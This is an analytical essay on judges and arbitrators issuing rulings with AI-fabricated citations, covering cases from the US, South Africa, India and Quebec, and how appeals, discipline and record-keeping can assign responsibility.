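A judge's signature on a ruling shows who must answer for a mistake, but not what caused it. Suppose a ruling cites a case that does not exist. If the judge signed the ruling without reading it, the judge needs to change that habit, or perhaps needs fewer cases. If a clerk secretly used a forbidden chatbot, the judge needs to supervise the staff better. If the court's approved research tool invented the case, every judge who uses the tool needs a warning, and somebody should check their recent rulings. A judge who "takes full responsibility" without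 finding out which of these happened may leave the cause uncorrected.

So the argument needs a different first premise. To judge an explanation, the person who demanded it needs some evidence that doesn't come from the person explaining. Two American judges provided a good test of this in 2025.

### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The investors claimed that its directors and officers had misled them while the company sought approval for one of its treatments. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers sent Neals a letter about errors in his opinion. According to Grassley's (2025) summary, Neals had attributed statements to the defendants that they said they never made, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited, and misstated the outcomes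 of some cases.

Teachers, students, parents and others sued to stop a new Mississippi law, House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in the state, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law for a short time until the court could consider the case more fully.

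His order had errors that anyone with the case file could have noticed. According to Arrington (2026), *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, it listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. It also quoted four phrases that were not in the law, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, the same day Neals received his letter.

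Both judges removed the faulty documents from the docket, the court's public file. Neals issued a new opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit (Law360, *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*). In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention AI. Wingate replaced his order on 23 July. Mississippi's attorney general then asked him to explain the errors, and some lawyers speculated that AI had caused them (Vance and Bose, 2025, *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*). On 1 August, Wingate refused to restore the original order to the docket and called the errors "clerical".

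By then everyone knew who had signed the two documents, but the judges still hadn't explained what happened. An anonymous source told Reuters that a temporary assistant had used AI in the New Jersey case. The judges themselves admitted the AI use only after Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them on 6 October. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and called on them to restore the original orders to the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

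The table sets out the replies that Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) sent through the head of the federal courts' administrative office.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting from public information on the docket |
| Was it allowed? | No; an unwritten office policy forbade it, and so did the law school | The letter does not mention a policy against it |
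| Stated cause | "Human error": an early, unreviewed draft went onto the docket | "A lapse in human oversight": an early, unreviewed draft went onto the docket |
| Time from the order to the letter | 112 days | 93 days |
| Changes | A written policy against generative AI in research and drafting, and stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases |
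| Original back on the docket? | No | No |

Grassley published the letters on 23 October, praised both judges for their honesty and called for permanent rules on AI in the courts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

This case counts against both the signature objection and the original argument. Wingate could presumably have asked his clerk in July what had happened and told the parties that afternoon. But the parties had no way to make him share the facts, and they had a practical reason not to push too hard, since he was still deciding their case. A perfect log of the Perplexity session would not have helped them unless someone had the power to open it.

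### What the letters left out

The letters were an improvement on "clerical" because they identified the tool, the kind of person who used it and the task, which is more than most litigants ever learn. But their explanations of what went wrong still have several gaps.

Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself before it went out under his name, so readers can't tell whether he skimmed a bad draft or never saw it. For a reader worried about independent judgment, whether the judge read the draft is probably the most important fact in either case.

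Both judges' letters also include the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and they describe the standard review process in nearly the same words. Perhaps one judge borrowed from the other, or both worked from a common draft, which would be normal enough for officials answering the same inquiry. But because the shared wording describes two different accidents, readers can't learn much from it about either one.

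Wingate's corrective measures don't quite match the cause he gave. Printing every cited case is a good way to catch an invented one, because an invented case can't be found and printed. It would not catch 11 wrong plaintiffs, although a second clerk comparing the order with the file might. But if the cause was that someone posted a draft that had skipped review, another round of review won't stop it from happening again. Requiring the judge to personally approve the final version of anything before it goes onto the docket would address that more directly.

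Neals's ban has a similar problem. He had already told his staff not to use generative AI, but the intern used it anyway. Putting the rule in writing will help if the intern had forgotten or misunderstood it, but it won't do much about an intern who knows the rule and expects nobody to notice. His staff can't avoid ordinary research tools with AI built in, so Neals reasonably exempted them, and some AI output will still reach his drafts.

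Other judges and law professors thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who trains other judges in AI, advised courts to move towards the technology. She said students who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in a judge's office assuming they can use it there. David Kemp, who teaches the subject at Rutgers Law School, would teach interns how to use it well and when not to. Both sides have a case. Which one is right about Neals's office depends partly on why the intern used AI, which Neals did not explain.

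Elish's crumple zone also fits the intern better than either judge. The intern chose to use ChatGPT and deserves blame for that. But interns do not normally decide when a federal court publishes an opinion. If somebody else released the draft, as seems likely, that person or the judge had more control over the harm than the intern did.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

On 18 August 2025, four weeks after the restraining order, Wingate blocked the Mississippi law again with a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case ended or a court lifted it. The state appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. The lawyers argued the appeal on 31 August 2026, and one question was whether another judge should take over the case (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

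Wingate's letter had not mentioned that his corrected restraining order still cited a nonexistent decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which came to light in the appeal. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, according to Robinson. Wingate had said the errors appeared because an early draft was posted instead of the final one. That can't be the whole explanation if one of them survived in the corrected order. Showing that his account was incomplete took evidence from outside the judge's office, which supports the revised premise.

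On 22 October 2026 the appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to give the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for himself and Judge Kurt Engelhardt, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". Besides the fabrications, he found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the orders. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but Smith wrote ten pages telling the next judge how to approach that question.

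Smith evidently did not know how much of the reasoning was Wingate's. He wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The remark combines two very different accusations, that a judge abused his office by bending the law for political reasons and that he neglected it by failing to notice a chatbot's mistakes. Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the July draft, and in his letter he described the mistakes as failures to check information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. No public evidence shows that AI produced the legal arguments Smith disliked, and judges also misread precedents without using AI.

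The court could act without settling this. It applied both reassignment tests from its earlier cases and found that each was met. A higher court can therefore take a case away from a judge without knowing who or what produced the errors, so the original argument overstates the problem. But reassignment protects only the parties in that case. Wingate keeps his other cases, and reassignment doesn't identify what to correct in his office.

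Wingate had taken the first order off the docket, and Smith wrote that the court was "grateful" and "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. The clerk's office was keeping a copy under its retention rules, but the public could no longer find the order on the docket. Wingate removed it because people without lawyers might cite it by mistake. A large "withdrawn" notice on the first page would have prevented that without hiding the evidence.

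Smith and Wingate also described the replacement differently. Smith wrote that the trial court had swapped the orders without explanation and backdated the new one to 20 July. Wingate wrote that the docket accurately recorded the removal and the replacement on 23 July. Both can be right, because a docket can record a replacement without explaining it, even if the new order carries the old date.

The court imposed no sanction on Wingate. The immediate harm fell on the plaintiffs, because the state can enforce the law again while the case continues before a new judge. The plaintiffs may ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the legal errors Smith found, but they had no part in the fabrications and have now spent more than a year on orders that are no longer in effect.

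### What can happen to a judge

Lawyers who file invented citations are often punished. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that judges can punish lawyers under the rules of procedure or report them to state licensing bodies, although it does not systematically count cases involving AI. In 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case about a lawyer's fees because both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*.

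No equivalent rule covers a judge's own orders. American judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their judicial acts, even when they act carelessly or maliciously. The only exceptions are non-judicial acts and cases completely outside the court's jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. The girl was told she was having her appendix out. The US Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge. A litigant therefore has no realistic hope of winning damages from a judge who failed to check a chatbot's citations.

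The usual defence of judicial immunity is that every case has a loser, and judges who feared being sued by the losers would decide cautiously instead of correctly. Appeals are supposed to correct judges' mistakes. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it makes the other routes to accountability more important.

One way to hold a judge to account is formal discipline. Under a 1980 law, anyone can complain about a federal judge's conduct, and the chief judge of the circuit can also start a complaint. The process can move quickly. In a case involving a Texas judge, the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit issued a complaint on 1 October, and an order of 16 October appointed a special committee to investigate it (Judicial Council of the Fifth Circuit, 2026). The council's statement does not connect the case with AI. A judicial council can censure a judge or temporarily stop assigning them new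 cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge from office, by impeachment.

The discipline law excludes complaints about whether a ruling was right. A litigant who complained that a judge had cited a nonexistent case might therefore hear that this was a matter for appeal. A complaint that the judge had let an intern's chatbot do the judging, or had concealed how the errors arose, would have a better chance. But the litigant would need evidence of what happened in the judge's office, and the lack of traceability makes that hard to get. Most disciplinary proceedings are also confidential, so the public usually can't tell whether a particular mistake led to a complaint. The appeal judges in Esquel, however, openly referred Richeri's conduct to the court that supervises him.

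Publicity works faster than discipline, but its weakness is that it needs no proof. It got Neals and Wingate to explain themselves after formal requests had failed. It also affected Xavier Rodriguez, the subject of Judge Jones's footnote about AI, although Bloomberg Government had reported two months earlier that he ran the AI tool only after releasing his order. Rodriguez suffered for talking openly about his methods, while a judge who uses a chatbot quietly and leaves no invented citations will probably never hear from a senator. Relying mainly on publicity for accountability therefore gives judges a reason to say less about how they use AI.

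### Clerks and software companies

Clerks and interns face consequences, but almost never in public. Neals and Wingate each wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the assistant's conduct, but neither named the assistant or described the action. Anonymity seems fair for the intern, because a student should not carry a federal court's error through a career. Clerks also share the judge's immunity from damages when they help with judicial work, because otherwise litigants could get around that immunity by suing the clerk.

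The federal courts' interim guidance reminds people who use AI, and those who approve its use, that they are accountable for all work done with its help. That wording covers clerks as well as judges, and possibly the managers who choose the tools. But it doesn't make them answerable to anyone beyond the judge or court that employs them. The courts also declined to give Bloomberg Government a copy of the guidance, so the public could not check what the rules required.

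The companies that make the tools are even harder to hold responsible. A litigant harmed by a chatbot's mistake in a ruling has no contract with the company that made it. The company can also argue that it warns users to check the output, and that the mistake caused harm only because a judge adopted it. Neither Neals nor Wingate blamed OpenAI or Perplexity in his letter. This was fair up to a point, because lawyers and judges widely knew by mid-2025 that chatbots invent cases, and a user who doesn't check the output is at fault.

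It would be less fair if the court had bought the tool for its judges and recommended it to them. If the supplier promised reliable citations and delivered invented ones, the court could demand a repair or a refund. The court would need a record of the session to make that claim, and the supplier's engineers would need one to find the fault. If an intern typed the question into a personal account and closed the window, the court and the company may both be unable to find out why the answer was wrong.

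## What an appeal court can review when the machine's part is unknown

The losing party usually wants the order changed, and the ordinary way to get that is an appeal. The two courts that reviewed the Esquel conviction disagreed about what appeal judges need to know to review a ruling. That depends on the kind of mistake, because appeal judges check some parts of a ruling themselves and take other parts largely on trust.

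### What appeal judges check and what they trust

To appeal, a party needs a ground, which is a specific complaint that the law allows the higher court to consider, such as that the judge misread a statute, overlooked a document or ran the hearing unfairly. Believing that one should have won is not enough. The appeal judges test the complaint against the record, which normally contains the parties' filings, the exhibits, the transcript of the testimony and the ruling. They rarely hear the witnesses again. The trial judge's notes, drafts and chatbot sessions are not usually in the record.

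The standard of review determines how closely appeal judges examine a ruling. The standards have different names in different countries, but the pattern is similar across much of the English-speaking world.

| Kind of question | Example | What the appeal judges ask |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Does a 90-day deadline in a contract bind the parties? | What is the right answer? |
| Fact | Which driver ran the red light? | Could a sensible judge have found this on the evidence? |
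| Discretion | Two years in prison, or three? | Did the judge consider the right things and stay within a reasonable range? |

Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial judge on the other two kinds of question. American courts overturn a finding of fact only for "clear error", and Canadian courts only for "palpable and overriding" error.

In *Anderson*, the case of the teacher who applied to be recreation director, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact. The trial judge watched the witnesses and could notice changes in tone and manner. Trial judges also become skilled at finding facts because they do it constantly. The parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge, and making them do it again would take a great deal of work and improve accuracy very little. If the evidence permits two views,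 the trial judge's choice between them stands.

Suppose Ms Hall and Mr Otto collide at a crossroads. Each testifies that the other ran a red light, and there is no other evidence. The trial judge believes Hall and orders Otto to pay $12,000. The two accounts are equally plausible in the written record, so the appeal judges will leave the finding alone. They assume the trial judge noticed something the record doesn't show, such as Otto faltering when a lawyer asked where he had been looking.

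Now suppose the judge gave the transcript to a text generator, asked which driver was more believable and adopted the answer. The program worked only from the transcript and never saw Otto falter. The appeal judges have the same transcript, so they would have no reason to prefer the program's answer to their own reading. But the ruling could look the same as one the judge reached alone, and they would still defer to it.

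This point shouldn't rest entirely on demeanour, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people who watch others speak detect lies only slightly better than chance. Two of the other reasons for deference also assume that a judge did the work. One is the judge's skill at finding facts, and the other is that the parties spent the trial trying to persuade the judge, not a program they didn't know about. Only the wish to save time and money applies equally well to a machine's finding.

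Sentencing discretion raises a similar problem. An appeal court would have upheld a fairly wide range of prison terms for Eric Loomis. If his COMPAS scores had led the judge to add six months within that range, the appeal judges could not have detected this by asking whether the sentence was reasonable, because it would have been reasonable with or without the extra months.

### The argument, premise by premise

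The claim that unclear attribution undermines appeal rests on an argument with four premises:

1. To win an appeal, the losing party must identify an error.
2. Some errors lie in how the judge reached the decision.
3. Nobody can see those errors in the text of the ruling.
4. The losing party has no access to the process behind the text.

If all four are true, nobody can successfully appeal against errors of this kind.

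In most appeals, but not all, the person appealing must identify an error. Some American states let the loser in a small claims court have a new trial in a higher court, so it hardly matters how the first judge reached the decision. Appeal judges can sometimes raise a point that neither side argued, as the Esquel panel did, but only if they notice it.

Countries differ on whether the way a judge reached a decision can itself be an error. In Canada, a failure to decide independently is a defect even when the outcome is defensible. Chubut's highest court came close to the opposite view when it declined to look behind the written reasons in Esquel. But findings of fact get special respect because of the way judges normally make them, so even a court that refuses to ask how a judge decided assumes, whenever it defers, that the judge decided in the normal way.

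The third premise is only partly true. Careless use leaves traces, such as invented cases, a chatbot's cover note or an argument that neither side raised, and these are good evidence that the judge didn't check the text. But a judge can let a program decide the whole case and still produce a ruling without such traces, as Drew did in the dispute over the tenant's deposit. Traces will also become rarer as programs get better at citing real cases, which could make the third premise truer.

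The fourth premise is true of the party but not always of the court. In August 2025, a trial judge in Vijayawada, India, refused to strike out a court-appointed commissioner's report in a property dispute, citing four cases that did not exist. The losing side went to the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, which asked the judge for an explanation. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed its references were genuine and had since failed to find them. The High Court accepted her explanation (Tilhari, 2026, listed in an online database under the mistaken title *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*).

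Other courts cannot or will not ask. Georgia's Court of Appeals may correct errors of law but may not hear evidence from outside the record. A South African appeal judge thought it would be improper to discuss suspicious citations with their author where the parties could not listen. A formal request like the Indian High Court's would partly meet that concern, because that court described the reply in a public order. But as the order describes it, the reply explained only the citations, not whether the tool had also suggested the outcome.

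The argument therefore holds only for findings of fact and exercises of discretion, and only when the ruling reads well and no court asks the judge how it was produced. A party can still challenge any misreading of the law, whether the judge or the machine made it.

### Correcting the reasons, whoever wrote them

The main objection to the argument is that an appeal court exists to correct bad reasons, and it can do this without knowing where they came from. The appeal judges can correct a ruling that misstates the law, and if the ruling gets the law right, the machine's involvement has not harmed the losing party. Tilhari took this view in the Vijayawada case. He upheld the order, holding that citing cases that do not exist is no ground for setting an order aside if the judge chose the correct legal principles and applied them correctly.

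A South African case about school fees shows how well this can work. When a couple divorced in 2019, the father agreed to pay for their two children's private schooling. In November 2025 he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to move them to a cheaper public school. Acting Judge Themba Khaba refused and ordered that they stay. The father sought permission to appeal, which would have suspended the order, so the mother asked Khaba to enforce it in the meantime. She had to show that the circumstances were exceptional, that the children would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the father would not suffer such harm if they stayed.

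Khaba ruled for her on 24 March 2026, in a judgment with at least 11 false or muddled references. Some gave a real case the wrong citation, and others attributed a passage from one case to another. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist. Khaba had cited it to show that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable, according to Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026). The father's lawyers looked it up because a car manufacturer seemed out of place in such a case. They also ran the judgment through AI-detection software, which reported a "high risk in terms of citation integrity", but this added little because a law librarian had confirmed the errors by hand. Both sides agreed that the mother's lawyer had not supplied the references, which ruled out one common explanation for the errors.

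Three judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026. In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) found the order correct and declined to discuss AI, and Judge Daphny Mahosi agreed. The father's lawyer had conceded that Khaba's judgment, whatever its faults, was not legally void.

Judge Ingrid Opperman reached the same result by different reasoning. She called AI the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* reference but did not find that Khaba had used it. The father's lawyer had argued that his client was entitled to have someone apply real law to his case, so Opperman did so herself, considering the mother's request afresh and granting it. The father had stopped paying the school fees in March 2025, although he could plainly afford them, and the children had been at the school since they were about three and four. Opperman added that if she had been able to conclude that a machine had really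 made the decision, she would have held that this infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide the dispute.

Wright and Opperman disagreed about the law. Wright thought that common circumstances could be exceptional if they mattered enough to the children. Opperman thought this conflicted with higher authority, and found the circumstances exceptional because of how the father had created the crisis. Neither needed Khaba's legal reasoning, so its origin did not affect the outcome of the appeal.

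However, this was an unusually easy decision to redo. The evidence was on paper and the father's wealth was undisputed, so Opperman could see everything that mattered. She adopted Khaba's view that the father had engineered the crisis by letting the children's enrolment lapse, but she could have inferred this herself from the dates. If the case had depended on which parent was lying in the witness box, she would have had to trust Khaba's impression or send the case back for another hearing.

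The father may still learn how the judgment came about, but too late for the appeal. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that Opperman referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, and that Khaba will have to explain himself there.

The objection also depends on appeal judges noticing the bad reasons, and sometimes they don't. *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, decided by the Supreme Court of India in 2026, began when a bank asked a company tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024. Of the six precedents at issue, three did not exist and the other three contained invented passages. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision a year later and repeated the list of precedents without noticing anything wrong.

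On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside. It said that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents affected it only indirectly. This is hard to reconcile with Tilhari's approach in the Vijayawada case, which the Supreme Court of India (2026) had already agreed to consider. In that case, the Supreme Court had described reliance on invented precedents as misconduct, not merely an error, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*.

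The Indian rule is simple, and it gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But the bank, whose lawyers had not cited the false cases, lost a decision it had held for almost two years and might well have deserved. The court also expressly left the rightful use of AI alone, and its rule doesn't cover a judge who lets a program weigh the evidence and decide the case, as long as every citation is real.

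### When the court may not correct the reasons

A Quebec court annulled a decision on similar facts, for a reason unrelated to zero tolerance. The case was *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Sheehan, 2026), and the decision came from an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties had chosen from a list of ten. A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for places it had kept available for a public health authority. Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days, but the notice arrived almost three years after the authority's refusal. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

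In his own analysis, the arbitrator relied on an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed. On 22 April 2026 the court concluded that he had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool. It annulled his award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The courts in *FJL v TGO* and the Quebec case had different powers, which is why one looks lenient and the other strict. The South African judges could examine the merits, but a Quebec court asked to annul an arbitration award cannot. Even a bad mistake of law by the arbitrator is normally no reason for it to intervene. It can check only a few things, such as whether the arbitrator followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan noted that an appeal court, which can look for errors in the decision itself, might uphold a ruling despite a breach of procedure like the one in the Quebec case.

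When a court cannot correct a decision-maker's reasons, it has to care more about how the decision-maker reached them. Appeal judges are partly in this position whenever they defer on a question of fact. They can reject an absurd finding, but if two drivers blame each other for a crash and the evidence supports either account, they can't replace the trial judge's choice with their own. Their confidence in the finding then depends on somebody having made it properly.

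The Quebec court's inference is open to question. All five authorities were invented, which shows that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but not that a machine decided the case. He may have concluded that the notice was late, which it was, and then asked a chatbot for support. The court said that proper research might have led him to reconsider. It might also have confirmed his view, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar contractual duty to give notice, as the judgment explains. But the health authority acknowledged that a different arbitrator had reached the opposite conclusion on the same issue in another dispute, so the result was not certain.

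Sheehan allowed decision-makers to use AI for help with research, translation and citations, provided they keep responsibility for the reasons. An award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the judgment as allowing a court to uphold an award when the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. A court can apply that test only if it has some idea of what the machine did. In this case every authority was false, so the court could assume the worst about the machine's part. If only one authority in five had been false, the court would have had much less evidence of what the machine did.

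The Georgia divorce mentioned earlier falls between these cases. The wife, who had moved to Texas, said her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he obtained a divorce without her. The trial court's order refusing to reopen the case relied on two cases that did not exist. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The appeal court fined the lawyer $2,500, mainly over 11 false or irrelevant citations in her appeal brief, but made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the false cases in the order.

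The appeal court had no transcript of the hearing, so it would normally have presumed that the trial judge followed the law, and the wife would have lost. But she had rebutted that presumption by showing that both authorities were fictitious. Watkins held that the court could not meaningfully review such an order, vacated it and directed the trial court to hold a new hearing. The appeal judges could not work out the right answer themselves because they had neither sound reasons nor a record of the evidence.

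### Four rulings on one collision

Four versions of the ruling on Hall and Otto show what an appeal court gains by knowing how a ruling was made. In each, a text generator read the transcript and suggested believing Hall, and the judge adopted the suggestion without weighing the testimony. The reasons look sound in two versions, while the other two add a false claim that Otto admitted speeding.

| Reasons | Machine's part | What Otto can do on appeal |
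|---|---|---|
| Sound | Known | Argue that no judge decided whom to believe, and ask for a new hearing |
| Sound | Unknown | Very little; the court defers to the finding and he loses |
| Unsound | Known | Challenge the false admission and the whole choice between the drivers |
| Unsound | Unknown | Challenge the false admission, but probably nothing else |

The second ruling best supports the argument from appeal. Otto has a good ground for appealing but no way to discover it, and the appeal judges defer to an assessment of the witnesses that no judge made.

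In the fourth ruling, the main objection seems to work because Otto can prove from the transcript that he admitted nothing. But the appeal judges may then strike out the admission and uphold the order because the judge "also preferred Ms Hall's evidence". They would have corrected the visible mistake but deferred to a finding whose mistake they could not see. In the third ruling, they would know that striking out the admission was not enough.

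When two accounts are equally plausible and no judge has assessed either, an appeal court has no good basis for saying that the order was right. If a traffic camera had shown Otto running the light, the court could uphold the order on the footage alone, however the judge had reached it. The first ruling will trouble people who care mainly about outcomes, because Hall may have been telling the truth and a new hearing will take time and cost both drivers money.

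### Choosing a remedy

An appeal court that finds something wrong has several remedies, and it needs to know more to use a narrow remedy than a broad one.

| Remedy | What the court needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one finding | The right answer, and that the mistake affected nothing else | Hardly any |
| Decide the question itself | That the record contains all the evidence that matters | The party may lose the chance to have this new decision reviewed |
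| Order a new hearing | That the existing reasons cannot support the order | Delay, and witnesses may have to testify again |
| Send the case to a new judge | That the first judge might not approach it afresh | The same delay, and a judge who has to learn the case |
| Annul the whole ruling | That something went seriously wrong | The sound parts are lost with the rest |

A court can combine several remedies. The Quebec court annulled the award and required a new arbitrator. India's Supreme Court annulled two decisions but sent the case back to the same tribunal and asked it to decide within two weeks if possible. In the Mississippi case about diversity programmes, the appeal court vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

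A good record can allow a much narrower remedy. In the case of Mr Lind's leaking roof, the record shows that one wrong date led to the lower award, so an appeal court can correct the date, restore the missing $3,000 and leave the rest of the ruling alone. Without the record, the appeal judges could not be sure that the trial judge had simply overlooked Lind's telephone call. They might send the whole question of damages back, and the legal fees could easily exceed $3,000.

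A record might also have saved the Quebec arbitrator's award. If a dated draft had shown that he decided the deadline issue himself and asked a chatbot only for supporting cases, the court would have had much less reason to find that he had delegated the decision. The court might still have annulled the award because he cited five authorities that did not exist, but it could at least have considered whether his use of the chatbot was tolerable. Instead, the care home and the health authority have to start again on a dispute that began in 2021.

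Records can sometimes lead to a larger remedy. In the third collision ruling, the visible error alone would have justified only a correction, but the record justifies a new hearing. Traceability helps the court choose a remedy that fits the mistake, which is often narrower than annulment but occasionally broader than either party expected.

### Who should have to prove it

The party who complains about a ruling normally has to prove the complaint, and the presumption that judges do their work makes this harder. In *Cojocaru* the losing side could compare the judgment with the winning side's written argument, but a party who suspects the judge used a chatbot has no such document to compare.

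Courts sometimes move the burden of proof to the other side because that side has the evidence. This reasoning doesn't work well here because the judge has the evidence and is not a party to the appeal. Hall knows no more than Otto about what the judge typed into a program.

Courts have eased the burden in three ways, all of which depend on a visible error. The health authority in the Quebec case argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that under the ordinary civil standard, AI use only had to be more likely than not, and anyone could see that the citations led to unrelated cases. In Georgia, two false citations were enough to displace the presumption that the trial court had followed the law. In India, the losing party need not show that invented precedents made any difference.

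In a hypothetical set of 1,000 appeals against findings of fact, a program weighed the evidence in 50 cases, but the court system kept no record of which ones. Visible blunders appear in 15 of those 50 rulings and in 10 of the other 950, where a lawyer or clerk caused them.

If the losing party must prove that a program did the weighing, at most the 15 who can point to a blunder will succeed, and 35 findings that no judge made will stand. If the winner must disprove it, nearly all winners will fail for lack of evidence, and the courts will rehear about 950 cases unnecessarily. A middle rule could have courts look more closely when a blunder is visible. They would then examine 25 cases, including 15 (60%) in which a program did the weighing, but would still miss the other 35. Changing the burden of proof can't correct those without also causing many unnecessary rehearings.

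Records could show an appeal court what the machine contributed to a ruling. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests a similar use of records, called "deference to audit", for American government agencies that use AI. Courts now defer to agencies partly because of their expertise. Under the proposal, courts would instead ask whether the agency had properly scrutinised and documented its AI systems. This would give agencies that want courts to trust their decisions a reason to keep good records.

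The idea applies fairly naturally to appeals, because deference to a trial judge also rests on trust in how the judge made the decision. A judge who used a program on disputed evidence would have to disclose it in the ruling, and the losing party could ask a judge outside the case to examine the sealed record. The appeal court would defer as usual to the finding on that evidence if the record showed that the trial judge had weighed it, but not if the record was missing or showed that the program had done the weighing.

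The idea is less fair for courts than for agencies, because a judge's poor records damage the winner's case, while an agency's damage its own. This is a good reason for appeal judges to withdraw only their deference and leave the order standing until they have looked at the evidence themselves. A winner with strong documents would then usually win again without a new trial, but Hall, who has only her own word against Otto's, would have to testify again.
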